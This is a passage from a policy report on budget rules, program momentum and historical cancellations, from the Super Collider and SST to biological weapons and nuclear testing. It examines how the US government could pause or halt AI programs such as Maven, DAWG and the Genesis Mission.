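With rollover, the pause costs the agency nothing only if Congress leaves the saved money alone. If Congress subtracts it from the next budget, the agency does no better than it would with no rollover and a steady budget. Liebman and Mahoney prove a similar result in their model, where an agency that expects Congress to take back every saved dollar will never save any. Caps on rollover also limit how much an agency can keep. Canada lets its agencies carry over up to 5% of their budgets, which in this example would let the agency keep $5 million of the $27 million.

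It is unclear how often Congress punishes agencies for underspending. *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending* (Fichtner and Michel 2016) reports that the budget scholar Fred Thompson calls the idea an urban legend. Thompson argues that officials draw up the next budget, and Congress enacts it, before anyone knows what an agency has left over. His argument assumes that Congress passes its budgets on time, but Liebman and Mahoney note that from 2000 to 2009 it never finished all its annual spending bills before the fiscal year began. Members could therefore often have seen the September figures first. Employees of Missouri's state agencies told an auditor that they worried about losing future money if they didn't spend all they had. Such a worry can discourage a manager from pausing a program even if cuts are rare.

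An agency can also avoid much of the loss. Only uncommitted money expires, so an official who expects a pause can sign contracts first and then order the contractors to stop work. This protects the agency's budget, but taxpayers pay extra to wind down the contracts if the halt becomes permanent.

The deadline gives an agency a reason to spend its money, but not necessarily on AI. The Pentagon, for example, spent $225.6 million on furniture in September 2025, according to Open the Books. If the appropriation covers other equipment or services, a manager who pauses an AI purchase in July can spend the money on those by September. The full $27 million is at risk only if Congress has reserved it for AI or the agency has nothing else ready to buy.

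### How well rollover works

The best American evidence on rollover comes from the Justice Department. Since 1992 it has been able to move some unspent money into a fund for IT and related projects and use that money for up to five years. Liebman and Mahoney found that the department made 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. Its other spending rose about as much that week as other agencies' did, so rollover is a plausible cause of the difference in IT spending.

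The evidence on quality is far thinner. Only one of the department's 15 projects in the ratings data began in the last week. It had the highest score of the 15, but one project is not enough to show that rollover improves quality.

Using their model, Liebman and Mahoney estimate that with full rollover Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13% and still get the same value. A three-month grace period would capture almost three-quarters of that benefit. It would also let an agency pause a program briefly without losing the money, if it could sign the delayed contracts by the end of December.

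British experience suggests that rollover might not end the rush. UK departments can save unspent money, yet their spending still jumps at the end of the year. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues from UK data that the cause is procrastination rather than saving for emergencies. Liebman and Mahoney tested one version of this explanation, that the worst contracting offices also spend latest. They found a similar drop in quality when they compared projects within the same office, but that does not rule out procrastination by every office. The dispute matters less for halting a program than for efficiency, because officials with rollover could pause without losing their money even if they still procrastinated.

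### Where the deadline matters little

Deadlines affect spending much less in programs whose money lasts longer. Liebman and Mahoney found very little year-end surge in purchases of military weapons systems, which have long planning horizons and special appropriations. In their simulations, moving from one-year to two-year budgets gave 70% of the benefit of full rollover, and moving to three-year budgets gave 90%.

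Departments also differ widely in how much they spend in September, the last month of the fiscal year. In September 2015 the State Department did 34.9% of its contract spending for the year, while the Energy Department did only 5.7%, according to Fichtner and Michel. An even pace would have been 8.3%. The Genesis Mission belongs to the Energy Department, which has little September rush, and draws mainly on money that does not expire, so it would lose little funding if it were paused at the end of the fiscal year.

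Even a strict spending deadline explains a hurried contract better than it explains a program that lasts decades. Every October the agency gets new money and could spend it on something else. If it funds the same program year after year, the cause is probably something else, such as officials' reluctance to write off past spending, or contractors and members of Congress who want the work to continue.

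### The squeeze on military AI software in 2026

The rush also depends on having money left in September. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), some military commands were already short by early summer 2026 because the war with Iran had drained their operations and maintenance accounts, which pay for training, repairs and most of their AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and discloses that the company would gain from the extra funding the article calls for.

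The shortage was real, whatever Lackey's interest in it. In May the Pentagon's acting comptroller told House appropriators that the war had cost $29 billion so far, a figure the department admitted was incomplete. The head of the Navy said the 2026 budget had not been prepared for the war, and the service was already cutting exercises and flight hours. It is less certain how much the shortage affected AI software. In June President Trump directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but the emergency budget request that followed contained no dedicated money for AI software. It did include $17.3 billion for operating costs. Lackey warned that without more money the shortage could stall the president's plans.

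In Liebman and Mahoney's terms, the war made the first part of the year busy. The agency in the earlier example would have spent 69 of its 100 by midyear and would have been choosing carefully how to spend the rest. In such a year, a commander who paused an AI contract would not have to look for something to buy in September, because training and repairs would use the money at once. Other commanders might even welcome the pause.

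That same summer, the Pentagon was hurrying to commit tens of billions of dollars of reconciliation money. A department can be short of money in one account while rushing to spend what is in another, because Congress limits what each account can pay for. The budgetary cost of pausing a military AI project in August 2026 would therefore have depended heavily on which account funded the project.

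## Program momentum and the record of cancellations

Psychologists and economists have explained why officials often keep funding a program even when its results are disappointing. But governments have also canceled many programs, some after spending billions, which suggests that program momentum is weaker than commonly believed.

### Why people keep a project going

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play a finance executive. Some chose which of a company's two divisions should get $10 million for research, while others took over after a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told half of each group that the chosen division had done badly, and asked everyone to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had personally chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division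 about $9 million or less.

Researchers call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Staw and Jerry Ross later studied it in real projects, including the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. The plant's expected cost rose from about $75 million in the 1960s to more than $5 billion, and its owner gave it up in 1989 before it had run commercially. The company continued at first because it expected a profit, later because its managers had reputations to protect, and by the end because it had put so much money into the plant that abandoning it threatened bankruptcy. It abandoned the plant only after New York State agreed to rate increases that covered much of the loss.

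Government programs create similar attachments. Specialists build careers on skills that few other employers want, and a laboratory built for one purpose needs such work to justify its upkeep. Promises to partners can be even harder to escape. In 1964, a new British government wanted to abandon the Concorde airliner but stayed in the project after its lawyers warned that France could sue, because the two countries' treaty had no exit clause.

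Some of this is ordinary arithmetic, not bias. Suppose a finished project would be worth V, finishing it would cost R, and shutting it down now would cost K. A government that ignores past spending altogether should still finish when

V − R > −K, or V > R − K.

Construction lowers the remaining cost of a project, and new contracts raise the cost of cancelling it. A project worth $5 billion that costs $8 billion is a bad idea at the start. But once the government has spent the first $4 billion, and cancelling would cost $500 million, finishing is the better choice. Finishing then costs $3.5 billion more than cancelling and produces something worth $5 billion.

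The Superconducting Super Collider was a giant particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in Texas. In April 1992, GAO, Congress's auditor, told Congress in *Federal Research* (1992) that the collider's funding would become more likely to continue as the investment grew, even if costs rose. Congress canceled the project 18 months later. The formula suggests why the forecast failed. In 1989 an Energy Department official had promised to build the machine for $5.9 billion or not at all. By late 1993 the government and Texas had spent about $2 billion, but the projected total had reached almost $11 billion. That left about $9 billion still to spend, more than the price promised in 1989 for the whole machine.

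Staw and Ross proposed having someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it, and making failure less threatening to managers. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tested both ideas in a working organization because most of the earlier evidence came from students. They found conditional support for the first and none for the second. In government, elections can put the first idea into practice every few years by replacing the officials who started a program.

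### Technology programs that outlived their case

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues examined six federal programs with commercial aims: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They judged only the satellite program a clear success and four of the others near-total failures. Research often produces results only after the politicians who voted for it have left office, whereas a big demonstration plant brings contracts at once. Officials therefore have a reason to build before the technology is ready, and then to keep building. As the Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle* summarizes it, politicians treat such programs like other spending, "as a way to reward constituents". Cato adds that supporters may hesitate to admit that one project has failed because they fear opponents will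 use it against the whole program.

The most relevant cancellation to halting an AI program on safety grounds is that of the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. The reactor would have produced plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and in 1977 President Carter tried to cancel it to discourage other countries from building similar ones. Congress kept funding it through the rest of his term. In 1983 the Senate refused further money because the estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to about $4 billion.

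The other cases are more mixed than the book's title suggests. Congress set up the synthetic fuels corporation in 1980 and abolished it about five years later, after oil prices had fallen, which is not a long life for a federal program. Regulation's *New Technology Policy?* nonetheless puts the waste at $3 billion and quotes Cohen and Noll's remark that the program "had a quality of madness". (Cato, a libertarian institute that opposes such subsidies, publishes the magazine.) Success can also weaken the case for public money, as when NASA gave up most of its successful satellite research in 1973 on the ground that industry could now pay for its own.

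Cohen and Noll's six cases show that support for a program can continue for a decade despite a bad economic case. Six cases are too few to show how often this happens, and Cohen and Noll chose large programs.

### The bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project, the secret US effort to build an atomic bomb, is the usual example of a program that continued after the original reason for it had gone. It began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 a US intelligence mission found that the Germans had made almost no progress, but the American work sped up, according to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave at that point.

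Makhijani (1995) argues in *"Always" the target?* that the Manhattan Project had become unstoppable because it had absorbed so much of the wartime economy that its officials needed a result to show for it. Jack Madigan of the War Department predicted that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded and would investigate nothing else if it failed. James Byrnes, who ran war mobilization, gave President Roosevelt a similar warning in March 1945. The War Department had turned Harry Truman away when he tried to look into the project as a senator in 1944. Secrecy kept critics out, but it also made failure riskier for officials, because Congress would have learned about the spending and the failure at the same time.

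Rotblat's colleagues had other reasons to stay. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account* that the most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the majority had no moral scruples about the matter and were content to let others decide. He was the only one who had acted on the news from Germany, but he could not argue the point with anyone else because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to reveal his real reason for leaving.

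The rival explanation is that the reason for building the bomb had disappeared only for the scientists. In May 1943 a committee of senior officials discussed where to use the first bomb and favored a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than the Japanese would. Makhijani found no evidence of plans to use the bomb on Germany, though he calls the record fragmentary. Bernstein (2005), in *Why We Dropped the Bomb*, dates the shift toward Japan to mid-1944 and believes the United States would have bombed Germany if the weapon had been ready. On either account, the people in charge still had an enemy to use the bomb on. Rotblat recalled General Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Bernstein treats that motive as real but secondary.

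Much of the historical argument concerns the bomb's use, not its construction. *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a middle position, associated with the historian J. Samuel Walker, in which Truman hardly made a decision because everyone took the bomb's use for granted. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025), from the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, argues that Truman took no part in the decision. These accounts are good evidence of momentum in Bernstein's sense of inherited assumptions, but they don't show whether work on the bomb would have continued if the war had already ended.

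Finishing the Manhattan Project also made financial sense. Spending and staffing peaked around 1944, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, and the project had already cost nearly $2 billion when Truman inherited it. Little remained to be spent and the bomb was almost ready, so an official who ignored past spending would probably have finished it too. Staffing and spending fell quickly after the autumn of 1945, although the United States went on making bombs.

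The German case shows that news about a rival may not stop a program. By the time the news arrived, the bomb had other intended uses, and the scientists most likely to object did not know what they were.

### How long agencies and programs live

Famous cases cannot show how often government organizations disappear. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tried to measure the rate. He found that of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923, only 27 had disappeared by 1973, or about one in 300 each year. This finding helped establish the idea that government organizations are close to immortal.

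Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman had missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Kaufman had also counted only agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, each from its first year. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, though 251 out of 426 is 59%. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so roughly one agency in 26 ended each year on average, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

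Part of that gap comes from definitions. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it changed its name, location and function, even if some of its staff and work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board. This difference is crucial for a halt because a government could close an AI office, be counted as having ended it, and leave the researchers doing the same work under another name.

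Lewis used a hazard model to estimate how different conditions change the chance that an existing agency will be terminated in a given year. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House as it was under divided government. War multiplied the risk by about 2.5, as presidents reorganized to fight. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action, which supports the Energy Department's wish to put the Genesis Mission into law.

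Agencies were most at risk of termination when unified control of government passed from one party to the other. They were then about 20% less likely to survive ten years and 25% less likely to survive thirty. This suggests that a program's momentum depends heavily on its founders or their allies staying in power.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress regularly cut or ended them. The risk rose as the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had passed the program. An agency can survive the end of most of its programs, so program survival is a better test than agency survival of whether a program can be halted, although the study excludes military programs.

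Agencies created between 1946 and 1997 were less likely to be closed when the deficit was high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money up front.

The inertia that protects a government AI program could also protect a law that halts it. *How long do policy changes matter?*, which draws on US state referendums, estimates that a policy that passes has a half-life of about 50 years. But that estimate is for policies that voters approved directly, and an AI ban would face much stronger commercial opposition than most of them.

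### Two projects that Congress stopped

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner in 1963. By the time Congress ended the project in 1971, the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it over three presidencies, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974). Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* traces the opposition from one campaigner, Bo Lundberg, to a citizens' league against sonic booms led by the physicist William Shurcliff, and then to a national coalition in 1970. Economists who thought the plane would lose money joined environmentalists in opposing it. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had chaired a White House review of the plane, testified against it while the administration kept the review's report private.

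In March 1971 the House voted 217 to 204 to delete $134 million for prototypes of the supersonic transport (SST), according to LCV's *SST I* (1971). The Senate agreed, 51 to 46. In Time's account, *How the SST Died*, President Nixon had appealed for the plane and the unions wanted it, but even Hubert Humphrey, who owed labor a great deal, voted no. Congress stopped the program even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already flying their own supersonic airliners and the White House had warned about national prestige. HistoryLink reports 7,500 layoffs.

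Two months later the administration tried to revive the plane. By then Boeing expected a restart to cost at least another $500 million, because it had begun to break up its team. The Senate refused by 58 to 37, a wider margin than in March, and then voted 92 to 3 to pay the manufacturers and airlines for their losses, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). Stopping had raised R in the earlier formula, and a halt of even a few weeks can make a program harder to resume.

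The Super Collider lost its support in a different way. Almost nobody attacked the science, and even Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a leader of the campaign against the collider, called it good science that the country could not afford. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) lists rising costs, poor accounting, few foreign contributions and the pressure to cut the deficit among the reasons for its defeat. Of the 113 first-term House members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, many of whom had just campaigned on promises to cut spending. Party control of the House had not changed, so the arrival of new members mattered more than party turnover.

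In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 against the collider, in the same week that it saved the space station by one vote, according to AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993). The station had many of the same problems but supported more jobs in more places. The Senate still wanted the collider, so the House had to vote again in October and rejected it 282 to 143, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives*. President Clinton signed the cancellation but called it "a serious loss" for physics, according to Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993).

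In October 1993, officials thought closing the site might cost $1.1 billion. By March 1994 the estimate was $568 million, excluding a $539 million refund that Texas was demanding, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). The department had terminated all but two of the 1,278 subcontracts it considered by February, keeping those two because they were cheaper to finish. Finishing the larger one would cost another $544,000, compared with $632,000 to settle it. GAO had expected the formula to have the same effect on the whole collider.

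### Two state AI programs

Governments have ended large AI programs before. Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. The next year DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began Strategic Computing, partly in response. DARPA promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In their history of the program, Roland and Shiman (2002) put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years.

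DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative wound down without a vote in Congress to end it. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran much of the work. He thought AI researchers had promised too much, and he cut AI funding hard while protecting research on faster computers. By 1993 the surviving work had moved into a wider government effort on high-performance computing. DARPA made these cuts while Japan's Fifth Generation project still had years to run, so an apparent race did not protect the AI work once a manager had lost faith in it.

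The Fifth Generation project ended more or less on schedule in 1992, after spending about $400 million. Its machines worked, but ordinary computers had improved so fast that few customers wanted specialized ones. The ministry had set a ten-year term at the start, and most of the researchers were on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, so they had jobs to go back to. A government that wanted an AI program to be easy to stop could copy both features. Even so, the ministry soon had another computing program under way, based on different methods.

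Both programs ended because they disappointed their funders, so they are poor guides to a halt now, when AI is improving quickly and most of the money is private.

### Giving up a weapon that worked

The US offensive biological weapons program is a closer match. The United States had developed these weapons since the Second World War, and sea trials in the 1960s had shown that aircraft could spread disease agents over very large areas. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and extended the renunciation to toxins three months later. The United States then destroyed its stockpiles and kept only defensive research.

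The decision came out of a National Security Council review. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favored ending the offensive program, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep part of it. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson argued that germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear arms, and that if the United States perfected them, it would show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

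Nixon could end the biological weapons program without Congress, and it had few defenders outside the Army. The government also found new uses for the program's facilities. In 1971 Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the program, into a cancer research laboratory.

Nixon was able to end most of the American biological weapons program quickly, but he could not make sure that everyone complied, at home or abroad. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own program. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had kept a small store of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

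### Paying the laboratories to stop

Nuclear testing had stronger defenders. The weapons laboratories had spent decades designing and testing bombs. When President Kennedy negotiated a ban on tests in the atmosphere in 1963, the Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the laboratories stayed strong and underground testing continued. The United States tested underground for another 29 years.

In 1992 Congress attached a nine-month moratorium on all nuclear tests to the annual energy and water spending bill. The momentum of another program, the Super Collider, helped the moratorium become law. President Bush disliked the moratorium, but the same bill funded the collider in Texas, his home state, and the election was weeks away, so he signed it.

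President Clinton extended the moratorium on nuclear testing and in 1995 backed a permanent ban. The directors of the three weapons laboratories had told him that they could maintain the arsenal without tests if the government paid for a large research program instead. That program, stockpile stewardship, uses supercomputer simulations, giant lasers and X-ray machines to study aging warheads. It soon cost about $4.5 billion a year. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, but the moratorium stayed in place for decades afterward.

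Compensation secured consent here because it came before the decision to stop and suited the people who could have objected. The laboratories could no longer conduct test explosions, but they kept their staff, their budgets and much of their prestige. The payments for the airliner and the collider came after Congress had voted to cancel them, so the money covered outstanding bills but did not win anyone's consent.

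The bargain was expensive, and it left the halt incomplete. Arms control critics complained that the government was paying for a better weapons establishment than it needed. The laser at Livermore alone cost about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the first official estimate. Stewardship also kept designers in practice, which made it easier for a later president to resume testing. An AI program that moved its researchers from building more capable models to testing existing ones would have the same weakness, because the people and computers would all still be there. That may be an advantage if the halt is meant to be temporary.

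### Stopping something that works

A government that halts AI because of an intelligence explosion would be stopping work that is going well, which happened in few of the historical cases.

| Program and year it ended | Who decided | Was it working? | Was danger the main reason? | Did others continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | President | Yes | Partly, through fear of their spread | Yes, the Soviet Union |
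| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | No prototype had flown | Partly, alongside cost | Yes, Britain, France and the Soviet Union |
| Clinch River reactor, 1983 | Congress | No, unfinished | No, cost | Yes, France |
| Strategic Computing's AI work, late 1980s | Agency managers | In part | No, disappointment | Yes, Japan |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Ministry | Yes, with few users | No, its term ended | Yes, the United States |
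| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Congress, then the president | Yes | Partly, through fear of their spread | Yes, France and China until 1996 |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Congress | No, one-fifth built | No, cost | Yes, Europe |

Other countries carried on with similar work in every case, which counts against the idea that no government will stop while a rival continues. But the stakes were lower than with AI. Nobody expected Concorde to give France a decisive military advantage, and the United States kept its nuclear arsenal when it gave up germ weapons and nuclear tests.

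In the two cases where a government gave up a dangerous technology that worked, the nuclear arsenal was probably a large part of the reason. The military could rely on nuclear bombs instead of biological weapons, and on simulations and proven designs instead of new nuclear tests. Officials who wanted to halt an AI program would need to offer its users a comparable substitute, and the obvious candidate is the AI they already have. An agency would therefore give up much less if a halt stopped only the development of more powerful systems than if it also withdrew existing ones.

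## Defense contractors, districts and military AI programs

Companies and members of Congress can keep a weapons program going after the Pentagon has tried to cancel it. Aircraft makers have had decades to build that kind of protection. Military AI programs have less of it so far and rely more on the officials who sponsor them and the commanders who use them.

### Front-loading and political engineering

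In *Defense Power Games*, the Pentagon analyst Franklin Spinney (1990) described two tactics that make weapons programs hard to stop. Front-loading means starting a program with little money while playing down its later costs. Political engineering means spreading the program's jobs and profits over as many important congressional districts as possible. By the time the real cost emerges, voters in those districts depend on the money, and their representatives have a reason to keep funding the program.

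Spinney argued that both tactics favor complicated weapons. Nobody can be sure what a complicated weapon will cost, so optimistic estimates are easier to defend, and its many subsystems give the main contractor more subcontracts to hand out.

Front-loading also works across the whole defense budget. Spinney's example is a five-year plan in which the total budget grows 7% a year and operating costs grow only 3%, which leaves room for spending on new weapons to grow 12%. Those rates imply that out of a starting budget of 100, about 56 goes to operations and 44 to new weapons. By the fifth year, the plan has 68 for new weapons. If Congress instead lets the total grow 2% a year, and operating costs grow 5% because the new equipment is hard to maintain, operations take 68 of the 108 available in the fifth year. That leaves 40 for new weapons, but the Pentagon has started enough programs to use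 up 68. In Spinney's account, it seldom cancels any of them and usually builds each weapon more slowly, which raises the cost of each one.

The F-35 fighter fits both descriptions. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to pay $233 billion for 2,866 aircraft. By 2012 it expected to pay about $396 billion for 2,457, so the average cost had roughly doubled, from $81 million to $161 million. The Pentagon had also begun production years before it finished testing, which Frank Kendall, then its acting head of acquisition, called "acquisition malpractice". The figures don't show whether the first estimate was a tactic or honest optimism, since either would produce the same pattern.

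Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, advertises suppliers in nearly every state, but William Hartung of the Center for International Policy calculated in 2014 that Texas and California had more than half of the program's jobs.

Spreading work across states and districts does not always save a program. Lockheed claimed that its F-22 fighter supported jobs in 44 states, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more of them. In February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to end funding for a second type of F-35 engine, although General Electric was developing it near Speaker John Boehner's Ohio district. In both cases Defense Secretary Robert Gates had campaigned for the cut and President Obama had threatened a veto. Gates was also planning to buy more of Lockheed's F-35s, which gave the company less reason to fight for the F-22.

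### Whether local jobs decide votes

Political scientists have mostly found that local defense money has little effect on how members of Congress vote. James Lindsay's *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990) found that a member's general ideology predicted votes on strategic weapons much better than the money at stake in the member's state or district. Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) similarly found that members work hard to bring contracts home, but that the contracts rarely decide how they vote on a major weapon.

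Congress has also restricted weapons backed by powerful contractors. In 1985 it capped deployment of the MX nuclear missile at 50 and barred tests of an anti-satellite missile against objects in space. *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 1991), which includes both weapons among its four case studies, finds that Congress's influence over nuclear weapons policy had grown dramatically since the 1960s.

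Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist at the University of Washington, mapped the facilities of the major military companies across the country and found that the most consistent supporters of military spending came disproportionately from districts that relied heavily on it. She acknowledged to UW Today (2014) that most statistical research had found no systematic effect of local benefits on support for military spending, but she thinks those studies missed that a factory matters more in a small town with few other employers than in a large city.

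Thorpe's data also show a large party gap in support for defense spending. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average Democrat scored 0.41 and the average Republican 0.88, according to *Appendix 5.1. Descriptive statistics*. That gap is about 1.4 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely members' scores vary. On Thorpe's measure of reliance, which combines defense facilities with low population density, the parties differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliance is therefore too similar in the two parties to explain why they vote so differently, though it may still explain why some members are more hawkish than others in their party.

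Part of the disagreement is about how to treat ideology. A typical study estimates something like

support = a + b × (local defense money) + c × (ideology),

where b is the effect of local money among members with the same ideology. But suppose that years of defense money have also made a district's politics more hawkish, and that each unit of money moves its representative's ideology by d. The full effect of the money is then b + c × d, and a study that reports only b will understate it.

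The history of the two parties gives some support to the idea that defense money affects ideology. In the 1950s, Democrats in Congress backed military spending more than Republicans did. Thorpe (2016), in *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, argues that this had reversed by the 1980s because defense contracts had gone to the South and West, where Republicans were gaining voters. But the South also changed parties for other reasons, above all race, and its voters may already have been hawkish. The effect is plausible, but this history cannot show how large it is.

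Voters' opinions also affect defense spending, whether or not their jobs depend on it. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) estimated that public demand for a stronger military in 1980 added almost $17 billion, about 10%, to the Pentagon's 1982 appropriation.

The case for ideology is stronger in explaining how the full House or Senate votes. A member whose district relies on defense spending can still have a large effect before any vote by chairing the committee that writes the bill.

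### How Congress rescued the E-7

The E-7 Wedgetail is a Boeing radar plane that tracks aircraft and helps direct air battles. The Air Force signed a $2.5 billion contract for two prototypes in 2024 and planned a fleet of 26 to replace its aging E-3s. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cancelling the program, citing rising costs, doubts that the plane could survive in a modern war, and the hope that satellites could do its job.

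Former Air Force leaders objected to the service's plan to shut down the E-7 Wedgetail program, and Congress sided with them. It gave the program $1.1 billion for 2026, when the Air Force had asked for only $200 million to shut it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink Suggests E-7 Program Remains Unresolved*. Senate appropriators pointed to the more than $2 billion already invested in the plane, according to the magazine's *Senate’s $852 Billion Defense Budget Saves Wedgetail, Keeps Space Force Flat*.

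The Pentagon again requested nothing for the E-7 in its 2027 budget. But in May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Tom Cole, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, that the plane "has a future" and that the Pentagon had asked the White House to restore the money. Cole's Oklahoma district includes Tinker Air Force Base, where the E-7 is due to replace the E-3, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth says E-7 Wedgetail ‘has a future,’ reversing planned cancellation*. Eight days later, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the budget amendment would be for $1.5 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Asking for $1.5B to Fund E-7 in 2027*. In June, Cole's committee included $1.55 billion for the E-7 in its bill.

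This looks like what Thorpe would predict. Thorpe's *Appendix 6.2. Economically reliant districts* lists Cole's district, with eight defense facilities, as reliant in 2005 and 2006.

But support for the plane extended well beyond Cole. The 2025 Senate committee bill that saved it passed 26 to 3, and probably few of those senators had much E-7 work in their states. The military argument for the plane also grew stronger. The war with Iran heavily damaged one E-3, and only a few others remain, according to Defense One's *In reversal, Hegseth now backs E-7 radar plane* (2026). The war cannot explain the first rescue, because Congress put the money into the 2026 budget before the fighting began in late February.

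Hegseth gave another reason. He said the Pentagon had wanted to drop the E-7 because it expected tight budgets and thought it had to give up old programs to pay for new ones. The administration had since asked for $1.45 trillion for 2027, 44% more than in 2026, so the Pentagon had less need to choose. The Air & Space Forces Association, an advocacy group, credits its own lobbying in *AFA Commends Pentagon for Support of E-7 Wedgetail* (2026).

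Cole's position helps explain who pushed hardest for the E-7, but not why so many others agreed. Local interest, military need and a growing budget all favored the plane, so their effects can't be separated in this case. The rescue was also partial, because the firm plan in May was for seven aircraft instead of the original 26. House appropriators refused to let the White House take money from the Navy's E-2D, another radar plane, to help pay for the E-7 (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*).

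### How Maven became a permanent program

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find objects and people in video from drones and other surveillance aircraft. Google supplied some of the technology but decided not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Other companies continued the work, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps commanders choose targets.

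In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million and initially covering five major military commands. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. He wrote that this would give it "stable funding and resourcing", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

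The new status gives Maven its own place in the budget and the five-year plan. It is also a signal to the Army, Navy and other services to start paying for training and maintenance. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that this signal was the main reason for the change. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said Maven was now in "as permanent a position as a program can get" in the department.

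Even so, each year Congress has to approve the money and the Pentagon rewrites its five-year plan. The $1.3 billion is the most the department can order under the Palantir contract, and it can order less. Long-established programs can also lose their contractors. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled the contract for a new ground control system for GPS satellites, and House appropriators then cut the related funding request, according to the Congressional Research Service.

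Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that the current stopgap also covers the Pentagon. If Maven's own budget line is new in 2027, the department would generally have to wait to use it, but could keep paying for existing work from the accounts that funded it before.

Maven's budget line would also make it easier for Congress to stop than the Genesis Mission, which has no line of its own, because Congress could strike out the line. A president would find Maven harder to stop than the Genesis Mission.

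But the Maven Smart System grew quickly without this protection. Probasco thought it succeeded because it had so little structure, and doubted it would have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier. Its strongest support seems to have come from the commands that used it. A former senior defense official said Maven could lock in Palantir for a decade if it becomes the main platform for the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors and weapons.

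### The drone group that asked for $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has much larger plans but much less secure funding. It took over the work of Replicator, which the Biden administration began in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, mainly for the Pacific. By most accounts, Replicator delivered only hundreds by its deadline. DAWG received about $226 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

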